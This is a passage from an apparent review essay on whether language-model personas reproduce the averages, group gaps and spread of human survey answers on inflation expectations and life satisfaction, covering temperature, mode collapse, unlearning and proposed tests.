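| Two-year and five-year expectations | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

People who think prices have risen quickly tend to expect them to keep rising quickly. Synthetic respondents show this link only weakly at a temperature of 0 and hardly at all at 1.5. Most other links also weaken at the higher temperature, although the one between one-year and two-year expectations strengthens. Some group gaps also change direction. In the survey, people in the top income bracket perceived 0.31 points less inflation than those in the bottom one. Personas in the top bracket perceived 0.87 points less at a temperature of 0, but 0.54 points more at 1.5. The added variation is mostly random, so it makes the total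 variation look right without giving each persona a coherent view.

GPT-4o did much worse at the same temperature. Zarifhonarvar found that its forecasts were stable at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, but at 1.5 the average one-year forecast was 122%, with a standard deviation of about 4,800 percentage points.

Changing the temperature also does little to bring synthetic respondents' answers closer to those of the real people behind their profiles. In the February 2023 data, the correlation between the two sets of answers ranges from −0.01 to 0.07 across both temperatures and all the questions. Demographic profiles can't predict individual answers well, but they allow better predictions than GPT-3.5 made. The regression on people's own answers explains 11% of the variance in perceived inflation and 3% in one-year expectations, which correspond to correlations of about 0.33 and 0.17. The regression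 has an advantage because the researchers fitted it to those answers. Even so, the profiles contain information about people's beliefs that GPT-3.5 didn't use.

In *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) tried to get more realistic answers by giving the model more information. Their simulated households have personal traits, earlier expectations from surveys, and posts from the social network X. Their simulated experts have professional backgrounds and can look up information with a search engine. The researchers repeated an experiment on how households and experts think economic shocks affect inflation and unemployment, and another on the house-price expectations of owners and renters. They also simulated the 2025 Michigan survey using data from before the model's cut-off.

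The simulated answers resembled the human distributions and kept important differences within and between these types of respondent, but they varied less than people's answers. The simulated respondents also recalled fewer kinds of information and described fewer chains of cause and effect in their explanations. Lin and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Earlier expectations helped most in matching the distribution, while personal traits mattered more for human-like reasoning. Prompting alone did not simulate people effectively. The study's best results depend on information about what people already believed, so it supports simulated households in general more than it supports demographic prompts.

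### What agreement on direction proves

These studies provide good evidence on averages and some evidence on group gaps. Zarifhonarvar checks mainly the direction of the gaps. Lin and colleagues compare the shapes of whole distributions, but for broad groups such as households and experts. Only Anesti and colleagues compare the size of income, class, housing and age gaps with those among real people in the same survey round. They report disagreement only for the whole sample, so we can't tell whether the groups whose members disagree most are the same in the simulation as in the survey. The Bank of England's survey collects no density forecasts, and Zarifhonarvar asked models for them but doesn't compare their widths with those of people's forecasts. The case is therefore largely about group averages, and it could hold for those even if the models' answers vary far too little, as claimed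 by Dalloul and Pfeifer, whose benchmark supports the opposing view.

Agreement on the direction of a gap between two groups is weak evidence that a model reproduces even their average difference, because random guessing would get the direction right half the time. A model could also do well by repeating its training data, since economists have written about these gaps for decades. GPT-3.5's training data appears to include information about the Bank of England's survey. When Anesti and colleagues asked the model about the survey, it described it and gave May 2021 as the date of the latest results it had.

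Models can also order demographic groups correctly by their average forecasts without simulating individual members. Zarifhonarvar gave GPT-4o data from the SCE and asked it to predict each group's average forecast. Its predictions for one-year inflation were 5.5% for incomes under $50,000, 4.5% for the middle group and 4.0% for incomes over $100,000. This gap of 1.5 points is larger than any that the four models in the first table produced through personas. GPT-4o may have taken the pattern from the data it was given, so the exercise doesn't show whether it had already learned the pattern in training.

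Repeating published findings doesn't explain all of the British results, however. GPT-3.5 matched the sizes of the income gaps in a survey round whose results could not have been in its training data. It also missed the age gap, even though economists had published evidence by 2016, well before its training data ended, that living through high inflation raises people's inflation expectations.

A comparison with official statistics suggests another explanation. Anesti and colleagues also estimated the inflation each group actually faced, based on what it buys. The table shows differences in inflation over the past year for two groups, in percentage points.

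| Comparison | Official estimate | People's perception | GPT-3.5 at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with mortgage minus council tenant | −1.54 | −0.10 | −1.23 |
| Aged 45–54 minus aged 16–24 | −0.46 | +3.96 | −0.80 |

In both cases the model is much closer to the official estimate than to what people believed. It may have used the profile and the listed price rises to estimate how much inflation would affect such a household, and reported that as the person's opinion. This would explain why it reproduced differences by income well but not differences by age, because the age gap seems to depend on memory more than on current spending. It doesn't explain why the model also produced regional differences that neither the official figures nor the survey supports.

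If this explanation is right, demographic prompts should work best where a group's beliefs follow from its material circumstances, and worst where they follow from experience, attention or ease with numbers. Evidence from one survey round and one 2023 model can't establish that. A better test would use several survey rounds from after a model's training cut-off and check whether the simulated gaps grow and shrink when the real ones do, since a model that had learned only the usual direction of each gap couldn't predict those changes.

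## The case that a simulated population is one respondent repeated

A language model prompted to forecast inflation as 6,000 different people may give its single best forecast 6,000 times, whatever the profiles say. The result resembles what economists call a representative-agent model, in which one typical household stands in for everyone. Researchers who study language models usually call this loss of variety "mode collapse", after the mode, the most common answer in a set.

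This view can explain much of what persona prompts get right. A model that has absorbed published survey results can track the median over the years without simulating individual people. Gaps between groups are harder to explain. The strict form of the view implies that simulated groups don't differ at all. Under a more cautious form, they differ far less than real groups do, and members of the same group hardly disagree.

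### How little the answers vary

Dalloul and Pfeifer, writing in Towards Data Science, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama-3 with the SCE, the Michigan survey and a survey of professional forecasters. Between 44% and 70% of people's answers were more than 3 percentage points from the most common one, but practically none of the models' answers were. The human range probably describes the household surveys, since professional forecasters rarely differ by as much as 3 points. In 2020 the SCE median and the median of Llama-3's personas were both about 3%, but 95% of Llama's answers fell within a 2-point range, while people's answers ran from about −25% to +27%.

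Dalloul and Pfeifer tried the usual remedies. They gave the personas more varied traits drawn from census data, told the models that they knew of no events after a certain date, and told them not to look up statistics. The answers stayed just as close together.

A single survey round can't show whether a persona has a lasting outlook of its own. Rillo therefore gave Llama-3-8B, the smaller Llama model, the same 200 SCE profiles every month for 13 months, nearly always with a news article from the persona's area or a neighbouring one. The average forecast followed the survey's, with a correlation of 0.76. The table splits the variance in one-year inflation forecasts into changes between months and lasting differences between respondents. Rillo also ran a smaller test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

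| Share of variance explained by | SCE respondents | Llama-3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1.8% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| Respondent | 47.2% | 6.0% | 6.1% |

Some people are consistently more optimistic than others from month to month, whereas the personas' answers rise and fall together. The 6% figure overstates how much the personas differ, because with only 13 answers each, their averages would differ somewhat by chance. Chance alone would produce about 5% for Llama and nearly 6% for Gemini. Chance also inflates the human figure, but removing its effect would still leave more than 30%.

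The gaps between groups also nearly disappear. Each figure below is a difference in expected inflation over the next year, in percentage points, holding the other traits fixed.

| Gap | SCE respondents | Llama-3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | −2.07 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| College minus high school | −3.63 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Income of $100,000 or more minus under $50,000 | −2.47 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
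| Aged 40–60 minus under 40 | +0.66 | +0.04 | +0.05 |

In Rillo's comparison, Llama's gaps for sex and income are about a tenth of the human ones, and its education gap is zero. The human gaps are larger than the gaps of about 1 point that D'Acunto and colleagues reported for income and education, probably because Rillo uses point forecasts rather than density means.

Expert personas are just as uniform. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had GPT-4o answer the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters as 2,368 experts, in 50 rounds from 2013 to 2025. For inflation in the following calendar year, the standard deviation in a typical round was 0.04 points among the personas and 0.24 among the human forecasters. At least half of the personas typically gave the same number. The researchers also collected 100 forecasts per round without a persona,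 and the typical error differed by 0.01 points, well within chance.

However, this experiment gave the personas little reason to disagree. Every prompt included the median forecasts from the previous round, so all the personas started from the same numbers. The researchers also kept only biographies with a neutral tone, which excluded economists described as optimistic or sceptical. They compared how accurate the forecasts were with and without personas, not how widely the forecasts varied. Iadisernia and Camassa note that Hansen and colleagues built personas from the backgrounds of real American forecasters and found that removing those personas made the forecasts less accurate.

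### Making a model forget the published figures

Dalloul and Pfeifer suspect that the models are answering from memory. The models' training text probably included consumer price index (CPI) tables, news reports about the New York Fed's survey and academic papers that reproduce its results. A model asked about inflation expectations in 2020 would then repeat the published figure, and an instruction to ignore that figure wouldn't remove it from the model.

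To test this, they used unlearning, which retrains a model so that it stops producing chosen material. They applied two unlearning techniques to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose parameters can be modified, to stop it from producing the monthly CPI series and the average expectations published from the SCE and Michigan surveys.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. A model normally learns by adjusting its parameters θ to reduce its loss, which is large when it gives a low probability to the correct text. Gradient ascent adjusts them to increase the loss on the material to be forgotten:

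L(θ) = E[−log π_θ(y | x)],  θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ),

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the text *y* after the prompt *x*, and η is the size of each step. If the probability of a published figure falls from 50% to 1%, the loss rises from 0.7 to 4.6. At 0.01% it reaches 9.2, and it has no upper limit.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** treats the same figures as bad answers and compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the retraining. In its standard form, it minimises

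L(θ) = (2/β) E[log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)],

where π_ref is the probability under the frozen copy and β is a positive constant. As the model's probability approaches zero, so does this loss. It can't go below zero, so the pressure to change the model weakens once the figure has become unlikely.

Each method also had a second objective, which rewarded the model for continuing to do well on other survey data, so that it wouldn't lose its general abilities. The effect on the spread was large:

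| | Exactly the most common answer | More than 3 points from it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning | 92% | 0% |
| After gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After NPO | 37% | 43% |
| SCE respondents | – | 44% |

The share of distant answers now almost matches the SCE's, but the distributions still differ. Both retrained models' answers remained more concentrated than people's and leaned slightly towards higher inflation. After NPO, only 20% of the answers fell between the most common number and the 3-point cut-off, so this model mostly gave either that number or one far from it.

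The retrained models did much worse at reproducing gaps between groups. Dalloul and Pfeifer used 30,000 personas to repeat an information experiment like the one Wu and colleagues simulated. Before receiving any information, the gradient-ascent personas came close to the human average and spread. But college graduates and the top income group had the highest averages, contrary to the human pattern. The NPO model's averages barely differed between groups, like the original model's, and the NPO model seems to have lost the wide spread it showed in the first test.

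Only the gradient-ascent model reacted differently to different information. In a subgroup containing 80% of its personas, facts about past inflation and the Federal Reserve's target, forecast and policy statement lowered expectations roughly as much as they had among people. The NPO and original models revised their forecasts by nearly the same amount whatever information they received.

A model can therefore give varied answers without reproducing the differences between groups. Removing the published figures by gradient ascent produced a wide distribution but put the education groups in the wrong order. If the figures had been hiding a varied population inside the model, simulated people with less education should then have expected more inflation than graduates. Raising the temperature similarly made GPT-3.5's answers more varied but reversed some of its group gaps.

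### Whether memory is the cause

The unlearning result fits the memory explanation, but it could have other causes, such as damage to the model. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a paper on the honesty of models after unlearning, links both gradient ascent and NPO to uncontrolled changes and a severe loss of general ability. It points out that gradient ascent can raise the loss by making the target text less likely or by making other text more likely. If a model used to answer 3% almost every time, either change shifts probability to other numbers, so the answers spread out even if nothing about the personas has changed.

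The survey data in the second objective might also have widened the spread. If those data included individual households' answers, the model could have learned from them that people sometimes expect 10% or 20% inflation. Two further tests would help separate these explanations. One would train the model on the survey data without making it forget anything. The other would make it forget an equally long series of unrelated numbers, such as rainfall records. If either test widened the spread as much, forgetting inflation figures wouldn't be the reason.

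The gradient-ascent model's average stayed close to the human average. If the average had been right only because the model remembered the published series, forgetting the series should have made it wrong. Either the model could work out a sensible figure without the series, or the survey data supplied one.

Models can use information that a persona shouldn't have. Rillo told a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to answer as of June 2010, then asked whether Donald Trump had been elected president. It answered no, but wrote in its reasoning that the election took place in 2016, so the date instruction hadn't removed the knowledge. In a related test, a larger Qwen3 model answered as of June 2019 and listed economic risks for the coming year. It mentioned COVID-19 or a pandemic in 0.4% of its answers, or 11.6% when Rillo also counted its reasoning.

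Rillo also reports a much higher figure, 95.6%, using a longer list of terms that includes "supply chain". This is weak evidence of hindsight, because the same list gave 79.6% when the model answered as of June 2018 about the following year, which ended before the pandemic. Most of these mentions are probably ordinary talk about trade and business.

A better way to test memory is to ask about periods after the training data ended. Llama-3-8B's ended in March 2023, and its personas still hardly disagreed from April to June. Rillo concludes that memory can't be the main reason for the lack of disagreement. That goes a little too far, because the model could still recall the figures for March, which were a reasonable guide to the next three months.

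Iadisernia and Camassa cover a longer period, with six survey rounds from 2024 and 2025 that GPT-4o couldn't have seen. For inflation in the following year, the personas' median forecast missed by an average of 0.13 points, compared with 0.19 for the human median. So the model could be accurate without remembering the outcome, though each prompt gave it the latest official data, the central bank's statement and the previous median forecasts to work from.

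These results suggest that a model's answers converge whenever one figure is the obvious choice, whether it comes from memory or from the prompt. This would also help explain why GPT-3.5's answers varied more in the Bank of England study. Its training data contained no figure for February 2023, and it had to combine the separate price rises that Anesti and colleagues listed. If this explanation is right, making a model forget old statistics will do little to vary its answers about next year when the prompts contain last month's inflation rate.

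### One respondent for each profile

Evidence on social attitudes contradicts the claim that personas hardly matter. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and put 15 questions about subjects such as trust, immigration and religion to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The persona explained a much larger share of the variance in the models' answers than in people's, which the researchers call over-determination. This simulated population is closer to one respondent per profile than to a single respondent repeated throughout.

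The models' answers were also more typical than real ones. Suchecki and Florès estimated the average answer of people with each profile, then compared it with individual answers. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but only 0.44 for the real people. The models' correlations with the answers of the particular person behind each profile were much lower, at 0.28 and 0.26. Repeating the questions didn't restore the missing variation between individuals. When GPT-5-mini answered each question three times for 1,000 personas, the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance among people that their profiles don't explain.

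The persona affects the model's answers most when it includes a detail close in meaning to the question. These profiles listed 21 personal values, such as how much the person cared about nature. Caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change. It accounted for 25% in people's answers, where country mattered more. Removing the three most influential details for each question halved the variation that the persona explained, and the model then relied on a few of the remaining details.

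The same personas gave nearly uniform answers to some questions and exaggerated differences on others. When asked how interested they were in politics, 89% of GPT-5-mini's personas answered "quite interested", compared with 33% of people. A fifth of the people had no interest at all, but only 0.1% of the models' answers were in that category. On whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, both models had a variance explained by the persona alone that was 1.2 times the total variance in people's answers.

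These questions aren't about economic expectations, but they suggest why inflation forecasts vary so little. Nothing in a standard demographic profile is as closely related to future inflation as caring for nature is to climate change. Income may come closest, and GPT-3.5 reproduced the gaps between income groups fairly well.

Still, giving each profile its typical answer wouldn't make forecasts as uniform as Llama's. In Rillo's SCE data, demographics explain 4.1% of the variance in forecasts, which have a standard deviation of 11.2 points. If a model gave every persona the average forecast of people with the same traits, its answers would have a standard deviation of √0.041 × 11.2, or about 2.3 points. If those answers were normally distributed, about 19% would lie more than 3 points from the most common one. Dalloul and Pfeifer found practically none that far away, so their models weren't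 using even the limited information in the profiles.

### Why other studies find group differences

Four of the five models that Dalloul and Pfeifer tested were also in Zarifhonarvar's experiment, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced fairly realistic income and education gaps. The choice of measure, not the choice of model, can therefore explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about Claude.

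Even if Claude's gaps for income, education, sex and age added up, the groups furthest apart would differ by only 1.8 points on average. A measure that counts answers more than 3 points from the most common one could miss these gaps entirely, so the persona could still have an effect when the score is zero.

Tests of statistical significance have the opposite weakness. They detect small gaps more easily when answers hardly vary, so a significant gap in a synthetic sample may be far too small to matter. Suppose 7,580 personas are split into two equal groups, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points within each. The standard error of the gap is about 0.01 points, so even a gap of 0.05 points would be highly significant. Among the same number of people with a standard deviation of 11 points, the standard error would be about 0.25 points, and the same gap would not be significant.

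Question format explains some of the remaining conflict. Claude's gaps come from density forecasts, while Rillo's come from single numbers, for which the human gaps are larger. The ranges in the Bank of England survey limit how extreme an answer can look, which reduces the human spread a model has to match. Shuffling the ranges for each persona also adds variation that doesn't come from the profile. The SD ratios Anesti and colleagues report are therefore not directly comparable with the near-zero spread in the American studies.

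Larger models don't solve the problem. Llama-3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B, but practically none of its answers were far from the most common one either. In Rillo's study, the gaps between groups in Gemini's answers were no closer overall to the human gaps than those in Llama-3-8B's answers. Size may still affect whether the gaps are in the right direction, but the models in these studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

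The effect of a model's age is also unclear. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave the most varied answers, but it also received a different prompt and question format. Suchecki and Florès cite research showing that training on human feedback makes models' output less varied, though they don't claim this caused their own results. They also cite a study in which GPT-3.5 gave almost identical answers to several social-science questions when asked repeatedly, so older models' answers aren't always more varied.

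The inflation studies on both sides used models released by mid-2025. Huang and colleagues tested newer models, but their prompts included each household's past answers as well as its demographic profile. We therefore can't tell from their results whether those models would still give nearly the same forecast for every persona from the profile alone.

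## The case that spread shrinks but its pattern across groups survives

A simulated population that varies too little can still show researchers which groups disagree most, even though it can't be used to measure how much they disagree. The middle position in the debate is that persona prompts produce roughly this result, shrinking the spread within every group by a similar proportion. The alternative is that the spread shrinks most in the groups that disagree most, which would make all simulated groups show about the same amount of disagreement.

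The main evidence for the middle position comes from Powdthavee and concerns life satisfaction, not expectations.

### Life satisfaction in rich and poor households

In September 2026 Powdthavee gave six models profiles of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents from 66 countries and territories, and collected one predicted life satisfaction rating per profile. The respondents had rated their own satisfaction from 1 to 10 and placed their household on a ten-step scale from the lowest incomes in their country to the highest. Average satisfaction rose by 0.22 points per income step in the respondents' ratings and by 0.24 to 0.28 in the models' predictions.

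Ratings varied more within poorer groups than within richer ones, both in the human data and in all six models. The table shows how much each model compressed the ratings and how well it preserved this pattern. Relative spread is a group's standard deviation divided by the average for the same source, and the slope is the change in relative spread per income step. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a model's ten relative spreads and the human ones.

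| Source | Average SD within income groups | Compression | Slope of relative spread | Distance from human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.17 | – | −0.049 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% | −0.087 | 0.147 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% | −0.046 | 0.100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% | −0.063 | 0.075 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% | −0.048 | 0.051 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% | −0.075 | 0.079 |
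| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% | −0.079 | 0.107 |

Claude and DeepSeek match the human slope, and the other four models overstate it. Powdthavee's main test, which compares all ten groups at once, rejected exact equality with the human pattern for every model. With so many respondents, such a test can detect small departures, so their size matters more than whether they were detected. Based on the study's human figures, a simulation with the same spread in every group would be at a distance of about 0.18 from the human pattern. DeepSeek is much closer than that, but GPT-5.6 Luna is nearly as far away because it greatly exaggerates the differences between groups.

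Patterns with different shapes can also have matching slopes. Among people, relative spread falls from 1.45 on the lowest income step to 0.85 on the seventh, then returns to about 1 on the highest. Claude's falls from 1.58 to 0.83, then rises to 1.22, so its richest personas disagree too much compared with its other groups. In absolute terms, the personas in every group disagree too little. Even the poorest, Claude's most varied group, have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for people on the seventh step, the most uniform human group.

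The pattern extends beyond income. Unemployed people's ratings have a standard deviation 1.25 times that of employed people's, and in the models the ratio runs from 1.12 to 1.38. Ratings also vary more among people who feel little control over their lives than among those who feel a lot, and more among people with less education than among graduates. All six models get the direction of both differences right. The income pattern holds within countries too, though less precisely. When Powdthavee ranked 65 countries by how steeply spread falls with income, the correlation between the human and model rankings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

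Older models reproduced this kind of variation between countries poorly, at least for averages. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found that in four models' predictions, income had about the same effect on average satisfaction in more and less developed countries, although the real effect is stronger in the less developed ones.

### Changing or deleting the stated income

A model might produce the income pattern because it has learned from published research that poor people's satisfaction varies more, and responds to the income stated in the profile. Or the pattern might come from everything else in the profile. Powdthavee separated these explanations in a second experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 and 2,000 of the respondents, 200 from each income step.

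In one condition, every respondent received all ten income positions in turn, with the rest of the profile unchanged. Each step up raised predicted satisfaction by 0.154 points on average. The slope of relative spread was −0.001, indistinguishable from zero. Spread was about 21% higher at the two ends of the income scale than where it was lowest, but it didn't decline with income as it does among people.

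In the other condition, Powdthavee deleted income from the profiles and grouped the answers by the respondents' real incomes. The slope was −0.054, compared with −0.055 when the profiles included income. The pattern also remained for Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though it became somewhat flatter.

So the stated income mainly moves the average, and the pattern in the spread comes largely from the other details. A model could still infer a household's rough income position from those details, which included education, occupation, social class and recent hardship, such as having gone without a cash income.

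The law of total variance shows how a spread pattern can arise without any knowledge of spread. For people in an income group *G* with other characteristics *X*,

Var(Y | G) = Var(E[Y | X, G] | G) + E[Var(Y | X, G) | G].

The first term on the right is the variance between different kinds of people in the group, and the second is the variance among people with the same profile. A model that gives each profile its typical answer can reproduce only the first term. If people on low incomes differ more in hardship, work and sense of control than people on high incomes do, their predicted ratings will also differ more. Changing only the income in each profile would then shift everyone's rating by a similar amount and leave the spread about the same.

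Powdthavee's comparison with ordinary regressions supports this explanation. The regressions predict one value per person and contain no rule about how much a group should vary, yet they produced a similar pattern, with a slope of −0.037. They were about 0.08 from the human pattern, closer than three of the six language models. However, the regressions had the advantage of training on real satisfaction ratings from the same survey, which the language models' prompts didn't include.

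The swap experiment also counts against the simpler explanation that groups with high average satisfaction have less room to vary because ratings can't exceed 10. Moving Claude's personas from the lowest income to the highest raised their average by about 1.4 points but didn't steadily narrow the spread.

The size of the compression is partly uncertain because Powdthavee collected only one answer per profile and used each provider's default sampling settings. Some of the variation may therefore be random, and the amount of random variation may differ between models, which could partly explain Gemini's much wider spread.

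### Answering by social type

If models give each profile its typical answer, they should also overstate how strongly people's characteristics predict their answers. Xie and colleagues tested 15 models against seven surveys, including the US Census and long-running British, American and Chinese household studies. According to Powdthavee's summary, the models' answers to single questions varied too little, while the associations between variables were often stronger than in the human data. In effect, the models replace varied individuals with a limited number of standard characters, each with the expected job, family and opinions.

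Powdthavee's figures fit this description. One income step raises average satisfaction by 0.10 within-group standard deviations among people and by 0.15 to 0.30 in the models. The models' gap between rich and poor is nearly the right size in points, but income appears to matter much more because their answers vary less within each income group.

The problem is worse for political attitudes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as large a share of the variance in simulated answers as in real ones. Within parties, the standard deviations of simulated answers were 41% to 91% of those of real answers.

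A model that answers by type can preserve the pattern of spread across groups, because a group with many types will still vary more than a group with few. But it can't reproduce disagreement among people of the same type. The pattern should therefore survive where a group is divided because its members lead different lives, but not where similar people disagree.

It also fails when spread shrinks so far that a group becomes unanimous. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared demographic groups in an American election survey with groups simulated by GPT-4 and a large Llama model. On abortion, more than 95% of members gave the same answer in 40% of the human groups and in 80% of the simulated ones. At least two in five groups therefore lost real disagreement when they were simulated. Rescaling can't recover that disagreement, because two simulated groups with almost no spread look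 alike however divided the real groups are.

*Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* found an exception to the view that models shrink the spread of answers but preserve its pattern across groups. People disagreed more within gender groups when answering questions about their perceptions, but none of the four models reproduced this. The models put nearly all the probability on one or two neighbouring answers.

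Other evidence suggests that models can understate differences between groups instead of exaggerating them. *AI as Respondent*, by Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, used language models to repeat experiments in which 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States rated descriptions of invented families. Older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, generally gave higher ratings for the same traits as people did, such as good communication, respect in the community and a higher income. But the variance of their ratings was 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people, and their ratings differed less between subgroups. They did not reproduce the differences between women's and men's responses at all.

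The two sets of results are compatible if the strength of a group difference depends on how closely the profile relates to the question. Party identification strongly predicts political opinions, and hardship strongly predicts life satisfaction. Age and sex are much weaker predictors of how a persona would rate somebody else's family, so the model relies on a general view of what a good family is. Suchecki and Florès found a similar dependence in their work on European attitudes.

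The strongest evidence against the middle position comes from the same international survey that Powdthavee used. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) gave models only demographic profiles and asked them about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. For each pair of groups, they measured how far apart the answers were in the survey and in the simulation, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs ranked in the same order, from most similar to most different, in both.

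The median score was 0.06 across 164 combinations of model version, question and answer method. Median accuracy was much higher, at 0.83 out of 1, but giving every group the survey's overall distribution was at least as accurate in 157 of the 164 combinations. More variety between groups didn't help either. In nine of 52 tests of models without extra training, the simulated groups differed more than the real ones, but only one of the nine scored above 0.1.

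Neither the subject nor the age of the models easily explains the disagreement, since happiness is close to life satisfaction and one of the models, GPT-5.6 Terra, belongs to the same generation as Powdthavee's. Group size may explain part of it. Powdthavee compared ten large groups, while many of the 687 groups probably contain few people, and sampling noise in their answers would lower even a perfect model's score. The measure also reflects differences in averages, not only in spread. But the most important difference may be that the profiles da Silva and colleagues supplied contained only demographics.

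### Whether the pattern carries over to expectations

Powdthavee's profiles contained much more than a standard persona prompt. Besides age, sex, education and work, they included how important family, work and religion were to the person, how much control the person felt over life, and whether the household had recently gone without necessities. They also included trust, confidence in institutions, perceived corruption and neighbourhood safety. Several of these come close to measuring life satisfaction itself. If the spread pattern comes from such details, a prompt that omits them gives the model less information for reproducing it.

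Demographics explain only 4.1% of the variation in inflation forecasts in the SCE, so there is very little demographic variation to preserve. Rillo found an even lower share, 3.2%, for expected house prices. Goldfayn Frank raises this as a general problem for simulated households. The few characteristics that define them explain little of the variation in real expectations, so it is unclear where the model's predictions come from. In the equation above, nearly all the human disagreement within an income group falls into the second term, which typical answers omit.

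The questions also differ in that people who rate their satisfaction are judging their own lives, which a profile describes, while people who forecast inflation are all predicting the same number. Forecasters disagree mainly because their information, memories and numeracy differ. In this respect, forecasting inflation is more like rating an invented family than rating one's own life.

If forecasts vary more among low-income households because some of them follow economic news and others don't, a simulation needs both kinds of household in that group. The prompts in the existing studies don't create them. Anesti and colleagues gave every persona in a survey round the same list of recent price rises. Rillo gave personas different news articles, about two-thirds of them from the persona's own area, but chose the articles at random, so nothing in the design would make the information more varied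 for poor households than for rich ones.

Income affects which prices matter most to a household, and GPT-3.5 reproduced the gaps between British income groups fairly well. If a model can work out how inflation affects different budgets, it might also produce more varied forecasts for groups whose budgets vary more. Powdthavee's findings don't establish this, however, and Powdthavee also leaves open whether the pattern extends to outcomes such as political attitudes, health and consumption.

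### A test on the Survey of Consumer Expectations

The data needed to settle the question already exist. The main SCE file that Huang and colleagues used contains 186,660 monthly responses from 24,592 people, half of whom appear in at least nine months. Researchers would first have to measure how much disagreement differs between groups of real respondents, by taking the distance between the first and third quartiles of the point forecasts for each income, education, age and sex group within each month, then averaging over months.

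The personas would contain only the same respondents' demographics, and the model would answer the same point-forecast question. The model should answer several times for each persona, to separate random variation from differences between personas. The test should report relative spread together with the SD ratio or a similar measure of compression. It should also check the order of the groups' averages, because the unlearning experiment in Towards Data Science restored a wide spread but not the correct order.

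Matching the pattern of spread across groups wouldn't be enough, because a model can do that by accident if some groups are more mixed than others. In Rillo's regression, SCE respondents with some college education expect 1.8 points less inflation than those who stopped at high school, and college graduates expect 3.6 points less. Suppose a low-income group has 30% graduates, 45% with some college and 25% with high school only, while a high-income group has 85%, 13% and 2%. If a model gave everyone the average forecast for their education level, its forecasts would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points in the low-income group and 0.8 in the high-income group. The low-income group would look more divided only because its members' schooling is more varied. A language model therefore has to do better than a regression on the same demographics, fitted to earlier months. It should also do better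 than a simulation with equal spread in every group.

The test must run long enough to reduce sampling error. If an income group has 400 people and their forecasts follow a bell curve, the standard error of the group's standard deviation is about 3.5% of its value, and the ratio of two such groups' standard deviations has an error of about 5%. Real forecasts include more extreme answers, so the true errors are larger. A year of monthly data would reduce them, but by less than twelve independent samples would, because most respondents appear in more than one month.

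The test months should also come after the model's training data ended. The New York Fed releases the main data with a nine-month delay, so in December 2026 the newest month is around March. That may leave only a few usable months for the latest models, and a slightly older model would allow a longer test.

Repeating Powdthavee's deletion experiment on these data would show where any pattern comes from. If the simulated answers of low-income groups still varied more after researchers removed income from the prompts, the other demographics would be producing the pattern. If the pattern disappeared, the model would be responding to the stated income, which Claude didn't do for life satisfaction. If there were no pattern even with income in the prompts, but real low-income households disagreed much more than rich ones, the middle position would be wrong for inflation expectations, though largely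 right for life satisfaction.

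## Whether models reproduce how unsure each person is

All the tests of spread so far compare different people's answers. Individual uncertainty is instead the width of one person's own density forecast, and it is the target researchers have tested least. In a model's output, it is easy to confuse with the model's uncertainty about what the person will answer or with the randomness of the model's sampling.

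Huang and colleagues report the answers of a real SCE respondent, a 66-year-old graduate in the Northeast with a household income between $100,000 and $150,000. One July, this person gave a 75% chance that inflation over the next year would be 4 to 8%, a 20% chance of 2 to 4% and a 5% chance of 0 to 2%. If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the middle half of the distribution spans 2.7 percentage points, which is the person's stated uncertainty.

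A model that sees only the profile can't predict with certainty what this person will enter. Suppose it gives even odds to two replies, one that puts all the probability on 2 to 4% and one that puts it all on 4 to 8%. The average of the two splits the probability evenly between the ranges, and its middle half covers 3 points, compared with 1 and 2 points for the replies themselves. The average is very close to the real answer, but only by coincidence, because much of its width comes from the model's uncertainty about which kind of person this is.

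By the law of total variance, the variance of that average is the sum of the average variance of the possible replies, which describes the person's doubt, and the variance of their means, which reflects missing information about the person. Only the second part shrinks as the model gets more of that information. A close friend, for example, might be certain that this person will be very unsure about inflation.

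Random variation in a model's answers across repeated runs also differs from a person's uncertainty, because it depends partly on the temperature setting. At a temperature of zero, the answers would not vary, however unsure the person was.

### Models that return only probabilities

Several companies now sell what they call decision models, which return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of writing text. An audit from October 2026 suggests that these probabilities mostly reflect how much people differ from one another, rather than how unsure each simulated person is.

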